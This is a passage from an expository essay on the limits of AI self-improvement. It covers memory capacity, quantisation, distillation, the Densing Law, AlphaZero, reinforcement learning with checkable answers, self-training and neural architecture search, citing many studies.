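Another way to look for slack is to ask how much of the network is in use. To measure how much arbitrary information a model can memorise, Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li trained models on invented facts and got about 2 bits per weight. Morris and colleagues used a different method and got about 3.6 bits per weight for GPT-type models. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Bojie Li, 2026) takes these figures as a working range for factual storage.

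At 2 bits per weight, a billion-weight model can store 2 billion bits, or 250 megabytes. Recording the year a university was founded takes about 9 bits if the year is known to fall between 1500 and 2025. The model could hold at most about 220 million such years, and fewer if it also had to record which university each belonged to. Any large collection of web text contains far more detail than that, so training has to leave most of it out.

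A network whose memory is full can still become more capable, though, by replacing memorised answers with a method. For example, a table of every product of two numbers below 10,000 has 100 million entries. At 27 bits each, they need 2.7 billion bits, which is more than the model can store, while long multiplication takes a few lines of code. The method frees space and also gives correct answers to multiplications outside the table. The storage limit applies to facts that can't be worked out from others, and most of what people want from a model is not of that kind.

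Engineers also shrink finished models by rounding the weights, for example from 16 bits each to 4. Suppose that rounding moves every weight to the nearest point on a grid with spacing s. The errors average about zero, and their average square is s²/12. In the approximation for small changes to the weights, the gradient term then cancels out on average, and the loss rises by about

(s²/24) × (the sum of the curvatures for the individual weights)

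Removing one bit from every weight doubles s and so quadruples the damage. Going from 8 bits to 4 multiplies the damage by 256, if the changes stay small enough for the approximation to hold.

In 2024, Kumar and colleagues reported that rounding harms a language model more when it has been trained on more tokens. Springer and colleagues found the same pattern in their noise experiments. One interpretation is that a network uses more of the digits in its weights as it trains. But the cause could also be greater sharpness, which Watts and colleagues' update rule reduces, so sensitivity to rounding is not a reliable measure of how close a network is to its best.

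*Pruning* removes weights or whole units from a network. Near a stationary point, setting a single weight w to zero raises the loss by about ½hw², where h is the curvature for that weight, so deleting a small weight in a flat direction barely changes the loss. If a network can lose half its weights without getting worse, some of them were redundant, but that doesn't show that the network would improve if those weights did something else. A useful role for them would still have to be found, usually by more training.

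Memory tests measure how much arbitrary data fits into a network's weights, while rounding and pruning measure how far the network can shrink before its behaviour changes. None of these measurements gives an upper limit on what a network of that size could do. A network with no spare bits and no removable weights could still be improved if some of what it stores is wrong, for example that Sydney is the capital of Australia.

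### The dispute over redundant weights

Forum members disagreed about what distillation removes. Some argued that compressing an image classifier only removes redundant weights, because any network that recognises cats has to detect whiskers, ears, fur and tails, and a smaller one can only detect the same features with less waste. Others replied that this describes pruning, whereas distillation trains a separate network that can represent the same judgements differently. They added that engineers routinely compress image classifiers to a tenth or even a hundredth of their original size.

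The opponents were right about the method, since the distillation loss doesn't make the student copy the teacher's weights or internal features. But making the student much smaller doesn't refute the more cautious version of the other side's view, because the student is still a network that has learned many features from examples, and nobody has found a short list of rules that recognises cats equally well.

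People have also disagreed about how close a well-distilled network is to the most efficient way of doing its job. Arithmetic is the easiest example for those who doubt that it is close. A computer chip can add two numbers with one instruction, while a billion-weight model uses about 2 billion operations to produce one token of the answer. Someone who understood what the weights were doing might replace many parts of the network that do tasks like this with ordinary code. They might also find algorithms that training never reaches, because gradient descent can only follow a path on which small steps keep reducing the loss.

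The reply was that arithmetic is a special case. A planning program can use a simple search procedure, but to plan well it must also judge which of thousands of branches are worth exploring. Those judgements depend on a lot of learned knowledge, and for work like that a distilled network may be about as efficient as possible. The case for the network is stronger here than for arithmetic, because programmers have mostly failed over decades to write such judgements by hand. But the claim that networks are near the limit is still an intuition about future discoveries, and both sides acknowledged that better algorithms might exist.

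Who is right about cats matters less for the argument about self-improvement, because arithmetic already provides an example. A network can do arithmetic nearly as well as its weights allow and still be a wasteful part of a larger system, and a harness with a calculator removes that waste.

### Repeated self-distillation

Distillation normally needs a better teacher, but a network can also teach a new network with the same architecture, trained on the same data. The new network can then teach another. Furlanello and colleagues called these students *born-again networks* in 2018. If each generation beat the last by a steady amount, networks could keep improving without new data, new designs or a larger teacher, which would count against premise 5.

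The first distillation step often works. *Self-Knowledge Distillation with Progressive Refinement of Targets* (2020) cites earlier findings that a student with the same capacity as its teacher can match or even beat it. Part of this gain may not depend on what the teacher has learned. *Label smoothing*, a common training trick, moves a little probability from the correct answer to all the others equally. The same paper points out that this is equivalent to distilling from a teacher that gives every answer the same probability on every input. Such a teacher has no information about the task, but imitating it can still help by making the student less overconfident.

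In 2020, Mobahi and colleagues proved for a simplified kind of learner that early rounds of self-distillation can help and that later rounds make the learner too simple for its task. A small example shows why. Suppose the training data contain a real pattern of strength 1 and a chance pattern of strength 0.4, which a perfect model would ignore. Training includes a penalty on complicated functions, so the network learns only part of each pattern. The share it keeps is

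s = d/(d + c)

where d is how strongly the data support the pattern and c is the strength of the penalty. With c = 1, and d = 19 for the real pattern and 1 for the chance one, the network keeps 95 per cent of the first and 50 per cent of the second. A student trained on the network's outputs applies the same shares to what is left.

| Network | Real pattern kept | Chance pattern kept | Squared error |
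|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 95% | 50% | 0.0425 |
| First student | 90% | 25% | 0.0195 |
| Second student | 86% | 12.5% | 0.0228 |
| Third student | 81% | 6% | 0.0350 |
| Ninth student | 60% | 0.1% | 0.1610 |

The first student has less than half the original's error, because it has lost much more of the chance pattern than of the real one. Little of the chance pattern remains after that, so later rounds mostly remove the real pattern. By the ninth student, the error is nearly four times the original's.

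Self-distillation can reduce error further than a better choice of penalty can. In this example, no value of c brings the original network's error below about 0.026 in one round of training, but the first student reaches 0.0195. The improvement is still limited by how much information the labels contain about which pattern is real.

Keeping the hard labels in the loss prevents the collapse. If each student gives equal weight to the labels and to its teacher, the error settles at about 0.027 over successive generations. Algebra shows that this is exactly the error the original network would have reached with double the penalty. Repeating distillation is then safe, but it achieves nothing after the first few rounds.

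Real networks are more complicated than this example, and a large one might keep improving for more rounds than it suggests. But the example shows that a longer series would need each round to add information the previous network lacked, whether from new data, a different teacher or a test of which answers are right. The ten speech networks met this condition to a modest degree, because their different random starts led them to make different mistakes. Self-distillation doesn't meet it when a network only copies itself, so it is good evidence for premise 5 in that narrow case.

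### The Densing Law

The strongest evidence against premise 2 comes from comparing small models released at different times. Xiao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Densing Law of LLMs*, defined a model's *capability density* as

density = effective size / actual size

A model's effective size is the number of weights a reference model would need to get the same benchmark scores. To estimate it, the team trained small reference models with 5 million to 828 million weights and fitted a formula for their loss on benchmark answers. They used larger models to fit a second curve that converts this loss into a score. They could then run both steps backwards to turn any model's score into an effective size. Density is the effective size divided by the actual size, so a model with 4 billion weights that scores as well as a reference model with 12 billion has a density of 3.

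Among 29 open models, the highest density doubled about every 3.3 months. Meta's Llama-1, released in February 2023, had a density below 0.1, while Gemma-2-9B and MiniCPM-3-4B reached about 3 the following year. MiniCPM-1-2.4B, released about four months after Mistral-7B, matched it with 35 per cent as many weights. According to Tsinghua University's *Sun Maosong's team proposes "Densing Law"*, a later version of the study, published in a scientific journal in November 2025, covered 51 models released up to April 2025 and found a doubling time of 3.5 months. At that rate, a model released a year later needs about a tenth as many weights to get the same scores.

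If this is even roughly right, the small models of 2023 performed far below the best that networks of their size could do. Xiao and colleagues also compared several pruned or distilled models with the larger models they came from. Only one, Gemma-2-9B, was denser than its original. The team thought the others might be less dense because they had too little training after compression. Distillation had evidently not removed most of the slack from those models.

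Defenders of the slow-progress argument can reply that the newer models were trained better, and that premise 2 was only about a network in its present setting. Xiao and colleagues attribute the rise in density largely to more and cleaner data. Llama-1 was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens and Llama-3 on 15 trillion. But if the gains came from data, they did not require a new architecture or training algorithm, so this defence of premise 2 weakens premise 3.

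Longer training alone can raise density considerably. The study defines effective size relative to reference models trained on 1 trillion tokens. Under the constants that Besiroglu and colleagues fitted, a model with 8 billion weights trained on 15 trillion tokens has the same loss as one with about 23 billion weights trained on 1 trillion. Its density is therefore nearly 3 with no other improvement. This is only a rough guide, because the calculation uses general text loss rather than benchmark answers. It suggests that longer training explains part of the thirtyfold rise since Llama-1, and that cleaner text, better methods or inflated scores explain a large part.

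The scores may be inflated. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that some developers tune their models towards popular benchmarks, and that training data can include material similar to the test questions. They also develop the MiniCPM models, which are among the densest in their study. Benjamin and Lawrence call the law "very suspect" in *sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes*. They object that Xiao's team measured density against its own family of tiny models, failed to control for obvious alternative explanations and overstated the statistical strength of its result. They also ask why the law counts weights instead of computation, since developers may be using more computation on each small model.

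These criticisms weaken the claim that density doubles steadily every three or four months more than the claim that small models have improved. Benjamin and Lawrence agree that newer models of a given size do better, often much better, on tests of knowledge and programming. We should be more careful about using the curve to predict future gains. Measured on one benchmark, density grew about 50 per cent faster after the release of ChatGPT. Xiao and colleagues attribute this to more investment and more open models to build on. A steady doubling time therefore doesn't show that each gain took the same effort.

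### Facts and skills

Li tested whether the same improvement extends to obscure facts. He wrote or collected 1,400 questions on subjects such as the founding years of museums and the research fields of little-known computer scientists. A model can't work out the answers by reasoning, so it must have stored them. Across 93 open models with 135 million to 1.6 trillion weights, each tenfold increase in size raised the share of correct answers by about 16 percentage points.

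Newer models scored barely higher than older ones of the same size. If the Densing Law applied to these questions, scores at a fixed size should have risen about 15 points a year. Li estimated a rise of 1.6 points a year, which he could not distinguish from zero. Better data and training methods had apparently not let developers fit noticeably more rare facts into the same number of weights.

Benjamin and Lawrence reran Li's analysis and found serious problems. They judged 131 of the questions to be ambiguous or wrong, and found that the code scored small models more generously than described in the paper. Fixing both problems cut the estimate of GPT-5.5's unpublished size from 9.7 trillion weights to about 1.5 trillion. But the flat trend over time held in every check they tried, including separate comparisons within each developer's models. They worked from an early version of the paper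 that penalised wrong answers. Li's revised version drops the penalty and gives nearly the same trend.

Li's evidence better supports a limit on the Densing Law's scope than the refutation he claims. He distinguishes stored facts from skills such as reasoning and following instructions, which better training can pack into fewer weights. The limit on facts also depends on the architecture. A *mixture-of-experts* model uses only some of its weights for each token, and Li found that its factual knowledge follows its total number of weights more closely than the number in use. Such a model can therefore store more facts without a proportional increase in computation per answer.

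The billion-weight model therefore has more room to improve its skills than its store of facts. It probably can't hold many more rare facts, however its engineers train it, though a harness could let it look them up. But later models of similar size have done much better at mathematics and programming. The engineers can no longer teach the model those skills with more of the same text or more imitation of the same teacher.

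## Improving the same network with a new training signal

A network converges only for a particular loss, so training on a different loss can still improve the same weights. This conflicts with premise 3, according to which the engineers can now improve their distilled model only with a new architecture or a new training algorithm.

Suppose 60 per cent of the web pages about a certain puzzle give the right answer and 40 per cent give the same popular wrong one. A network that predicts these pages as well as possible gives the right answer a probability of 60 per cent, and more training on them won't change that. If engineers instead reward the network for being right, it earns the most reward by giving the right answer a probability of 100 per cent. They need a way to tell which answer is right, but they don't need new text or layers.

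The objective is part of the training algorithm, so a defender of the argument could reply that the engineers have changed the algorithm, as premise 3 requires. This reply saves premise 3 but makes premise 4 harder to apply, because the engineers didn't have to search for anything. They can apply a published method to the weights they already have, and do so again whenever they find more problems with checkable answers.

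### More work on each question

The engineers can also get better answers without touching the weights, by letting the model do more work on each question. If each independent attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If a single attempt has a p = 1 per cent chance of being correct, 256 attempts include at least one correct answer 92 per cent of the time. The engineers still have to identify it. If the answer is a program, they can run tests on it. If it is a number, they can take the most common answer, which works unless the model keeps making the same mistake.

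A model can also use the extra computation to write out longer reasoning or revise a draft. In 2024, Snell and colleagues found that this could improve answers more than spending the same computation on a larger model, though not on the hardest questions. But the model has to repeat the extra work for every question. Training the network to give the better answer straight away would take less computation overall.

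### Search and imitation in AlphaZero

DeepMind's AlphaZero (2017), which learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself, does this. For each position, its network outputs a probability pₐ for every legal move a, and a value v, which forecasts the result of the game. Training repeats four steps:

1. The program searches ahead from the current position with 800 simulations. Each one follows promising moves to a new position, which the network evaluates.
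2. The share of simulations that began with each move becomes an improved set of probabilities, πₐ.
3. The program uses these shares to choose its move, and plays on until the game ends with a result z (1 for a win, 0 for a draw, −1 for a loss).
4. Gradient descent adjusts the weights to reduce (z − v)² − Σ πₐ ln pₐ, plus a small penalty on large weights.

The sum in step 4 is a distillation loss, with the search as the teacher. Suppose the network assigns a probability of 60 per cent to capturing a pawn and 40 per cent to retreating. The search finds that the capture loses a rook three moves later, and uses 600 of its 800 simulations on the retreat. Training then moves the network's probability for the retreat towards 75 per cent. In similar positions, the next search starts from a better guess and can use its simulations to look further ahead.

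The network plays much better with search than alone. AlphaGo Zero, the version that played only Go, was rated 5,185 with search and 3,055 with its network alone. On that scale, a lead of 400 points means winning about ten games out of eleven.

The loop works because the rules of the game determine who won, so a network that evaluates a position incorrectly eventually loses games because of it. The program can also play as many new games as it has computation for, while the engineers with the billion-weight model have to reuse their text.

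Progress slows when the search stops finding better moves than the network already prefers, because the search's move probabilities π then equal the network's own p, and training the network to imitate the search no longer changes it. A larger network or a longer search may restart progress, but no network can improve beyond perfect play. In chess, AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, then a leading program, after about four hours of training, and improved much more slowly over the next five hours. In a 2021 study of the board game Hex, Andy Jones found that playing strength levelled off at perfect play. Below that level, ten times more training could improve play about as much as fifteen times more search.

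AlphaZero went from random moves to superhuman chess with one architecture and one training algorithm, so premise 3 fails for board games. Whether it also fails for language models depends on what can supply the training signal that the rules supply in a game.

### Reinforcement learning with checkable answers

In mathematics and programming, the replacement is an automatic checker. *Reinforcement learning* makes outputs that earn a reward more likely. In the version most common for reasoning, an attempt earns 1 if its final answer is correct or its program passes every test, and 0 otherwise. A widely used algorithm called GRPO samples several attempts at each problem and gives attempt i the score

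Aᵢ = (rᵢ − r̄)/σ

where rᵢ is its reward, r̄ is the average reward for the group and σ is the standard deviation. If two of eight attempts are correct, each correct one scores +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training makes the first kind more likely and the second kind less likely. If all eight fail, every score is zero. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, point out that the hardest problems therefore teach the model nothing.

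In its January 2025 paper on the model DeepSeek-R1, the Chinese company DeepSeek compared reinforcement learning with distillation on two copies of the same 32-billion-weight network, Qwen2.5-32B. After more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning, the first copy solved 47.0 per cent of the problems on AIME 2024, a demanding American school mathematics competition. The second was trained on worked answers written by R1 and solved 72.6 per cent. This was a looser form of distillation than matching probabilities, since the second copy was trained only on the text of R1's answers.

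The teacher got much of its ability from reinforcement learning, so the distilled student's much better result favours premise 2 less than it first appears to. DeepSeek's R1-Zero, trained with rewards and no worked solutions, improved from 15.6 per cent to over 70 per cent on the same competition. The comparison also leaves out the compute used to train the teacher, which matters as much here as it did in Busbridge and colleagues' calculations.

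A more direct test of premises 2 and 3 is to apply reinforcement learning to a distilled network. Nvidia researchers did this in May 2025 with AceReason-Nemotron, which began as two of DeepSeek's distilled models. Training only on mathematics problems raised AIME 2025 scores by 14.6 percentage points for the model with 7 billion weights and by 17.2 points for the one with 14 billion. Both models' programming scores also rose by about 6 points. These gains came without changing the architecture or most of what the engineers in the example would call the training set-up, so distillation had left a lot of room for improvement.

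A month earlier, Hochlehnert and colleagues had already given reason to be cautious about such results. They re-evaluated many reasoning models under standard conditions and found that most reinforcement-learning methods gave much smaller gains than their developers had claimed, while fine-tuning on worked solutions generalised more reliably. Scores changed with the random seed, the wording of the prompt and even the hardware. AIME has only 30 problems a year, so one more correct answer raises a score by 3.3 percentage points.

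These warnings were published before AceReason-Nemotron and don't cover it. Its developers averaged the score over many attempts at each problem, which removes much of the luck in sampling but doesn't make the 30 problems more representative. Still, a gain of 17 points, with a smaller gain in another subject, is hard to attribute to chance. The gains of 2 or 3 points on AIME that many papers report are much less convincing.

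### New abilities or greater reliability

A model's average score can rise because it has learned to solve new problems, or because it more reliably solves problems it could already solve sometimes. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tried to separate the two by comparing models before and after reinforcement learning, varying the number of attempts allowed per problem. The trained models scored higher with one attempt (pass@1), but the originals overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On one benchmark, the original 32-billion-weight model led by about 9 points with 128 attempts.

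For example, suppose a network is tested on two problems, and training raises its chance of solving the first from 30 to 90 per cent but lowers its chance of solving the second from 2 per cent to zero. Average pass@1 rises from 16 to 45 per cent. Average pass@256 falls from nearly 100 per cent to 50, because before training, 256 attempts with a 2 per cent chance each would almost certainly have solved the second problem.

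Yue and colleagues concluded that reinforcement learning mostly makes a model more likely to produce solutions it could already reach. They read the original models' rare successes on hard problems and found that most of the reasoning was valid, so luck doesn't explain the result. The pattern also appeared in DeepCoder-14B, which its developers made by applying reinforcement learning to a distilled model. By contrast, a student distilled from a stronger teacher solved more problems than the original model at every number of attempts they tested. One of their supporting tests showed that the original models already gave a high probability to the trained models' reasoning, but it used only two competition problems, so it is weak evidence.

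Nvidia's ProRL researchers responded within weeks. They trained a distilled model with 1.5 billion weights, close in size to the one in the example, for more than 2,000 steps on about 136,000 problems of several kinds. They reported gains even on tasks that the starting model had failed no matter how many attempts it had. Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) note in *RL Grokking Recipe* that this evidence came from particular letter puzzles, and that such a varied training set makes it hard to tell what the model learned or why.

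Sun and colleagues therefore built a cleaner test from Manufactoria, an old computer game about sorting coloured robots. They invented a new programming language for it and wrote new puzzles, so no model could have seen the solutions. A 4-billion-weight model failed all 100 test puzzles in one family, with 128 attempts at each. Ordinary reinforcement learning didn't improve it, because no attempt earned a reward. The team then gave partial credit for each test case a program passed, and after about 100 steps switched back to rewarding only complete solutions. For about 450 more steps the model solved under 1 per cent of the puzzles. Its success rate then rose sharply and ended at 100 per cent.

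This is hard to describe as making an existing solution more likely. *Does RLVR Extend Reasoning Boundaries?* (2025) reports a similar result for a model that reads images of mazes. The original model never solved mazes that needed five or more steps, even with 512 attempts, but training extended its range from two steps to about six. Both studies used narrow families of puzzles, however. In a second set of tasks, Sun and colleagues found that trained models could handle harder versions of a problem and combinations of familiar skills, but failed when a solution needed an unfamiliar kind of idea.

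*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) helps explain why broader tests had given the opposite answer. Developers usually sample only about eight attempts per problem. If one of the eight succeeds, p is probably around one eighth, and pass@256 is already almost exactly 1. More training on that problem can barely raise pass@256, but it can still concentrate the model's probability on the methods it already uses most, which makes rare solutions to other problems disappear.

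In the main experiment, a 7-billion-weight model trained 20 times on the same 7,500 or so problems. Between the fifth round and the twentieth, average pass@1 on two harder benchmarks rose only from 37.3 to 37.7 per cent, while pass@256 fell from 75.2 to 70.6. Some problems that the original model had failed 256 times became solvable early on, but a larger number stopped being solved later, so the new successes didn't show in the totals. A few of these successes may not have been new, since a model with a 0.1 per cent chance of solving a problem on each attempt fails 256 times in a row about three times out of four.

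*The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) had described the opposite order, in which early training narrows the range of solvable problems and prolonged training widens it. The difference may be due to the training problems. ProRL used a large and varied collection, whereas Chen and colleagues trained their model repeatedly on the same few thousand. This reuse is also an important difference from AlphaZero, which can always generate new games.

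Two remedies concentrate training on problems the model can't yet solve. Chen and colleagues gave most of the weight to problems the model had failed in all eight attempts, and penalised the wrong answers so that it could still learn from those problems. On AIME 2025, pass@256 rose from 53.3 to 63.3 per cent, which is only three more problems out of 30, and it barely changed on three other benchmarks. Cai and colleagues instead showed the model 20 worked examples from a teacher before each of three rounds of reinforcement learning, choosing problems at or just beyond the model's limit. Across five starting models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, pass@256 rose by an average of 9.8 points, compared with a fall of 0.5 points under standard reinforcement learning.

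Yue and colleagues' finding therefore seems to hold for the standard recipe but not for reinforcement learning in general. So far the exceptions are small models, and most of the clear ones needed partial credit or help from a stronger teacher. Nobody has shown that a model can keep extending the range of problems it can solve over many rounds of this training.

Greater reliability alone is enough for premise 3. Suppose a task takes 20 steps and the model gets each step right 80 per cent of the time. It completes the whole task about once in 87 tries. At 99 per cent per step, it succeeds 82 per cent of the time, even though it hasn't learned any new steps. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) makes the related argument that a model trained on simple subtasks can combine them into long chains of reasoning that the original model never produced.

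### Self-training without an outside test

Checkers exist for only some of the things people want from a model. Without one, the engineers might simply train the model on its own output. Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026), in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, explain why this can't be relied on to improve anything. If the current model produces text with probabilities Q, and its successor R trains on unlimited samples of that text, the successor's average loss is

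H(Q) + D(Q‖R)

H(Q) is the unpredictability of the current model's output, which the successor can't change. D(Q‖R) measures the mismatch between the two models. It is never negative and is zero when R = Q, so the best possible successor is an exact copy of the current model.

With a limited sample, the copy gets worse. Diversity can be measured as the chance that two random outputs differ. Zenil and colleagues show that if each model exactly reproduces the output frequencies in N samples from the previous one, expected diversity is multiplied by 1 − 1/N in each generation. With N = 1,000, half the diversity is lost after about 700 generations. Real training is more complicated, but rare outputs are still at risk because anything missing from the sample is also missing from the next model.

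Mixing in outside data can stop the drift, even if the share of outside data shrinks over time, as long as it doesn't shrink too fast. In Zenil and colleagues' simple model, shares of ½, ⅓, ¼ and so on eventually remove all of the original error, while shares of ¼, 1/9, 1/16 and so on leave half of it. The correction doesn't have to come from people. Zenil and colleagues count the rules of chess, a proof checker and a measured running time as independent tests, so AlphaZero is consistent with their argument.

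A model might also provide its own correction by judging its answers and training on those it approves. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) identifies the quality of this filter as the main bottleneck, since a model that both writes and judges answers can amplify its own biases. In 2024, Song and colleagues formalized this idea as the *generation–verification gap*, which is the average quality of a model's answers after it filters them minus the average quality before. Training on the filtered answers can improve average quality by about this much.

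Suppose 40 per cent of a model's answers to some kind of question are right, 40 per cent contain slips and 20 per cent follow from a misconception. When the model judges its own answers, it accepts 90 per cent of the right ones and 30 per cent of those with slips. It also accepts 90 per cent of the answers based on the misconception, because the same misconception affects its judging. Each round trains the model to reproduce the answers it accepted.

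| Round | Right | Careless slips | Misconception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 40% | 40% | 20% |
| 1 | 55% | 18% | 27% |
| 2 | 62% | 7% | 31% |
| 3 | 65% | 2% | 33% |
| Limit | 67% | 0% | 33% |

The gain falls from about 15 points in the first round to 3 in the third, because the model runs out of mistakes it can detect. If it scored the misconception slightly higher than the truth, accuracy would eventually fall. An outside test that rejected the misconception would let accuracy rise to 100 per cent.

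Song and colleagues found that the gap in real models also shrank to almost nothing within a few rounds. On trivia questions there was hardly any gap at the start, since checking an answer takes the same knowledge as giving it. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (2026) reports further doubts that checking is always easier than answering, because the advantage depends on the problem, the writer and the judge.

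In January 2024, Yuan and colleagues trained a 70-billion-weight model to produce answers like those it had scored highly itself. Its win rate against GPT-4 Turbo rose from 9.9 to 15.4 to 20.4 per cent over two rounds of self-training, with little sign of slowing. But its answers also became more than twice as long, and the language model judging them tended to rate long answers higher, so length may explain part of the gain. The team stopped after those two rounds, so we don't know how long the gains would have lasted.

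R-Zero, a 2025 system, stalled much sooner. One copy of a model wrote mathematics problems, and another learned to solve them, treating its own most common answer as correct. For a model with 8 billion weights, the average score on mathematics benchmarks rose from 49.2 to 53.4 in the first round, but only to 53.8 and 54.7 in the next two. As the problems got harder, the accuracy of the answers used for training fell from 79 to 63 per cent.

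Small models are also harder to improve because they often judge answers poorly. In *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (2026), a 1-billion-weight model frequently changed correct answers into wrong ones when it revised its work. A 4-billion-weight model got better at logic puzzles about two or three people who each always lie or always tell the truth, but couldn't progress to puzzles about six to eight people without the true answers. The engineers with the billion-weight model would therefore gain much more from a good set of checkable problems than from the model's judgments of its own answers.

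Making new training text from existing text is more promising for them. Yang's Stanford doctoral thesis, *Continually Self-Improving AI* (2026), showed that a model could learn more from a fixed collection of human text by generating additional training text from it, without a stronger teacher. The model learns how related documents in the collection correspond, then writes new documents of the same kind. This is consistent with Zenil and colleagues, who allow that more computation can extract information that earlier training missed. A model that has already trained on all the available text may therefore still be able to learn more from it, although the amount of information in the original collection is limited.

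How well self-training works depends largely on the quality of the test. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, found the strongest improvement where formal checkers were available and the weakest where models relied on their own assessment. It also reports that few new systems still depend on unaided self-correction, and that most use feedback from running code, looking up documents or calling a solver.

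*Beyond Fixed Representations* (Cao and Yang, 2026) gives two reasons why the success in mathematics and programming may not spread easily to other fields. Some ideas can be tested reliably but slowly, such as those that need a biological experiment lasting months. Others have no adequate test when they first appear. The value of the concept of entropy, for example, became clear only through the theories that later used it. A proposed architecture mostly has the first problem, because its loss can be measured objectively but each measurement at full scale takes a training run.

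## Architecture search and what it has returned

Premise 4 is that the search for new architectures and training algorithms has diminishing returns. Researchers have tried to automate this search since at least the 1980s, and since 2016 they have put enough computation into it to leave a useful record of the resources used and the gains. Others have since checked many of the early claims and found that most of the gains were smaller than they first looked.

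### The parts of an architecture search

*Neural Architecture Search* (Elsken, Metzen and Hutter, 2018) divides an architecture search into three parts. The *search space* is the set of designs the search can propose. The *search strategy* is the method for choosing which designs to try, and the *performance estimate* is a prediction of how good each one will be, usually made without training it fully. The engineers with the billion-weight model might allow between 16 and 40 layers and a choice of five layer types, pick designs at random, and train each one for an hour on a sample of their text. The search can't find the best design if that design lies outside the search space, and it will pick the wrong one if an hour of training poorly predicts the result of a month.

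Search spaces can be enormous. In one space for image networks, each of 12 layers performs one of six operations and can take input from any combination of earlier layers. There are 66 pairs of layers, so the space contains 6¹² × 2⁶⁶, or about 1.6 × 10²⁹, designs. A search can test only a tiny share of them, so it has to use the results to choose which designs to try next, unless good designs are so common that almost any sample will contain one.

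### From 800 chips to one

Zoph and Le (2016), in *Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning*, trained one network, the controller, to write designs for others. For each layer, the controller chooses the size and number of the filters (small pattern detectors that the layer slides across an image) and which earlier layers to take input from. A program builds the network, trains it for 50 passes over the training images and measures its accuracy on 5,000 images held back for the purpose. The reward R is this accuracy cubed, which makes differences between good designs count for more. The controller's weights θ then change by

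θ ← θ + η(R − b) ∇ ln P(design)

where η is the learning rate, P(design) is the probability the controller gave to that design, and b is a moving average of earlier results. Designs that beat the average become more likely. This is the same principle as reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, except that each attempt requires training a whole network.

Zoph and Le's search trained 12,800 networks on 800 graphics chips (GPUs). *Efficient Neural Architecture Search via Parameter Sharing* (Pham, Guan and colleagues, 2018) gives its length as three to four weeks, while *Neural Architecture Search* (2023), a survey of a thousand papers, gives two. Either way, it took more than 11,000 GPU-days. The task was to classify images from CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 tiny photographs in ten classes. The best design the search found misclassified 4.47 per cent of the test images, and 3.65 per cent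 after Zoph and Le widened every layer by hand. A similar human design misclassified 3.74 per cent, and the best human design in their comparison misclassified 3.46 per cent.

They also searched for a small language model. On Penn Treebank, a standard collection of text, their best design cut *perplexity*, the exponential of the loss in nats, from the previous record of 66.0 to 62.4. The loss therefore fell by ln(66.0/62.4), or about 0.06 nats per word. Within a year, Melis and colleagues reached 59.5 with fewer than half as many weights by carefully tuning the hyperparameters of the LSTM, an architecture from 1997.

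*Regularized Evolution for Image Classifier Architecture Search* (Real, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2018) used evolution, which needs no controller. The program kept a population of 100 trained networks. In each cycle, it picked 25 at random, copied the design of the most accurate one and changed the copy at random, for example by swapping one operation for another. It then trained the new network, added it to the population and removed the oldest. Removing the oldest instead of the worst guards against designs that scored well by luck, because a design can only last if its copies also score well when the program trains them.

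This search trained 20,000 small networks on 450 GPUs in about a week. The team enlarged the winner, AmoebaNet-A, and trained it on ImageNet, which has 1.2 million photographs in a thousand classes. It classified 82.8 per cent of the test images correctly, compared with 81.5 per cent for the best human design of similar size, and used 28 per cent less computation per image. This is the clearest gain over human designers among the early searches.

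Both searches trained every network separately and then discarded the weights. Pham and colleagues avoided this in their system, ENAS, by making every design part of one large network, so designs that use the same operation in the same place share its weights. ENAS alternates between training the shared weights and training a controller, whose reward now comes from a quick test with those weights. A search took less than 16 hours on one GPU.

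Liu, Simonyan and Yang (2018), in *DARTS*, replaced the choice between operations with a blend of them. If a connection could use any of the operations o₁, o₂ and so on, its output is

ō(x) = Σ pᵢ oᵢ(x)

The shares pᵢ come from adjustable numbers αᵢ in the same way that a network's probabilities come from its logits. The shares change smoothly with those numbers, so gradient descent can adjust the design itself. Training alternates between adjusting the weights on half of the training images and adjusting the α values on the other half. When Liu and colleagues adjusted both on all the images, the designs did worse than the best of 24 random ones. At the end, the program keeps the operations with the largest shares and trains the resulting network from scratch. This selection is a built-in weakness of the method. A connection might be 40 per cent one operation, 35 per cent another and 25 per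 cent a third, but the final network would keep only the first, even though the search had trained it together with the other two.

The tables by Pham and colleagues and by Liu and colleagues allow a rough comparison. *Cutout*, a training trick that hides a random square of each image, lowers the error of almost any design.

| Network | Source of the design | Search cost (GPU-days) | Weights | CIFAR-10 error |
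|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-BC | Human | – | 25.6 million | 3.46% |
| Zoph and Le's best | Reinforcement learning | over 11,000 | 37.4 million | 3.65% |
| AmoebaNet-A | Evolution | 3,150 | 3.2 million | 3.34% |
| DenseNet, cutout | Human | – | 26.2 million | 2.56% |
| AmoebaNet-B, cutout | Evolution | 3,150 | 2.8 million | 2.55% |
| ENAS, cutout | Shared weights | 0.5 | 4.6 million | 2.89% |
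| DARTS, cutout | Gradient descent | 4 | 3.3 million | 2.76% |
| Random search, cutout | Best of 24 random designs | 4 | 3.2 million | 3.29% |

In 15 months the computation needed for a search fell more than 20,000-fold, but accuracy hardly improved beyond what people had achieved by hand. The networks found by search were much smaller, however. AmoebaNet-B matched the human design with about a tenth of the weights. Later searches were explicitly designed to find efficient networks. For EfficientNet (2019), Google used a search that rewarded both accuracy and low computation to find a small network, then enlarged it by a simple rule. The enlarged network matched the best enlarged AmoebaNet on ImageNet with about an eighth of the weights.

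### Random designs did nearly as well

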